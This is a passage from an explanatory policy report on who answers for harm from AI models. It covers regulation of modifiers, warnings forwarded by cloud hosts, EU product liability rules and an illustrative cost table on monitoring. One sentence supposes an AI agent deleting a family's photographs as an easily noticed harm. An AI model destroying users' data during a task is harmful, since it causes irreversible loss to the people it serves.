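Providers could ease several of the developers' problems with little effort. If the triage model's provider published its medical test cases along with the results, ten software firms could run those cases on their own assistants instead of each writing a set.

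### Who answers for a modified model

Dividing the work is harder when another firm trains a provider's model further, because neither company then knows the whole product. Williams and colleagues' paper on downstream developers compares three policies.

A government can directly regulate those who modify a model, for example by requiring them to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. These modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, so the rule would need criteria to identify the few who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A government can instead make the original provider responsible for reducing the risk of modification, through better safeguards or limits on what customers may change. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but providers may forbid useful changes, and the regulator may be powerless when the safeguards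 fail. The mildest policy is to add no new duties, publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing law on damages applies to modifiers, but this may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, including some duties for original providers in any law that regulates them, and holding rules for modifiers in reserve. This order makes sense for hosted models, because a provider that offers further training on its own servers can test the result or refuse a dangerous request. Rules for modifiers are likely to matter sooner for open-weight models, whose providers have no such control.

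### What cloud hosts could add

Unlike the provider or the hospital, a cloud company that rents out other firms' models knows which accounts use which model. It could use this knowledge without reading any messages.

If the provider discovers the fault in its model's ratings of women, it may not know which software firms to warn when they reach the model through a cloud platform. The host could forward a warning to every account that has used the affected version, without sharing its customer list with the provider. It could also keep old versions available for investigators and send a public body the totals by industry that Stein and colleagues want.

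They caution that customers expect confidentiality from a host, and that the host's figures could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. The host also can't judge whether a rating was medically right, so holding it responsible for triage quality would achieve little. And there is no host when a hospital runs downloaded weights on its own machine. But a law could reasonably require hosts to forward warnings, since doing so takes little effort.

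### Whether liability rewards monitoring

Regulation sets duties in advance, while liability makes a company pay after someone is hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The directive treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. In the hospital example, the dead woman's family could claim against the software firm. They could probably also claim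 against the model's provider if the model was defective, though courts have not yet confirmed that a model counts as a component.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes a manufacturer's liability depend partly on its control over the product after sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which the provider of a hosted model clearly has, so that provider can be liable for defects that arise after release. The provider of an open-weight model can publish a correction but can't install it, and it is unclear whether publishing one counts as control. The directive doesn't apply to free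 and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

On paper, a manufacturer cannot easily defend itself by saying it did not know about a defect. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the company knew. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

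In practice, a provider may still save money by not knowing about its model's faults. The invented figures below compare a provider that doesn't monitor its model with one that monitors it, repairs most faults and keeps records that victims can use in court.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| People injured in a year | 20 | 2 |
| Share who win compensation | 5% | 60% |
| Compensation, at €500,000 each | €500,000 | €600,000 |
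| Cost of monitoring and repairs | €0 | €300,000 |
| Total cost to the provider | €500,000 | €900,000 |

Monitoring prevents 18 injuries but costs the provider €400,000 more than not monitoring. It becomes cheaper only if more than 9% of victims would win without the provider's records. The directive's presumptions raise that share, and a company without logs will find them harder to rebut. But a victim first has to suspect the software, and doctors rarely report even the side effects of drugs. Liability therefore encourages monitoring when harm is easy to notice, as when an agent deletes a family's photographs, but may discourage it when the harm looks like bad luck. The Code of Practice's duty to monitor is most useful in those less visible cases.

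What each company owes also depends on how courts divide the damages. Under the directive, a victim can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. If each company owes only its own share, the victim bears the loss when a small software firm can't pay. A court would also have to set those shares, which is difficult when several failures combined to cause a death.

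Many harms fall outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with other claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gap and the renewed calls to fill it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.
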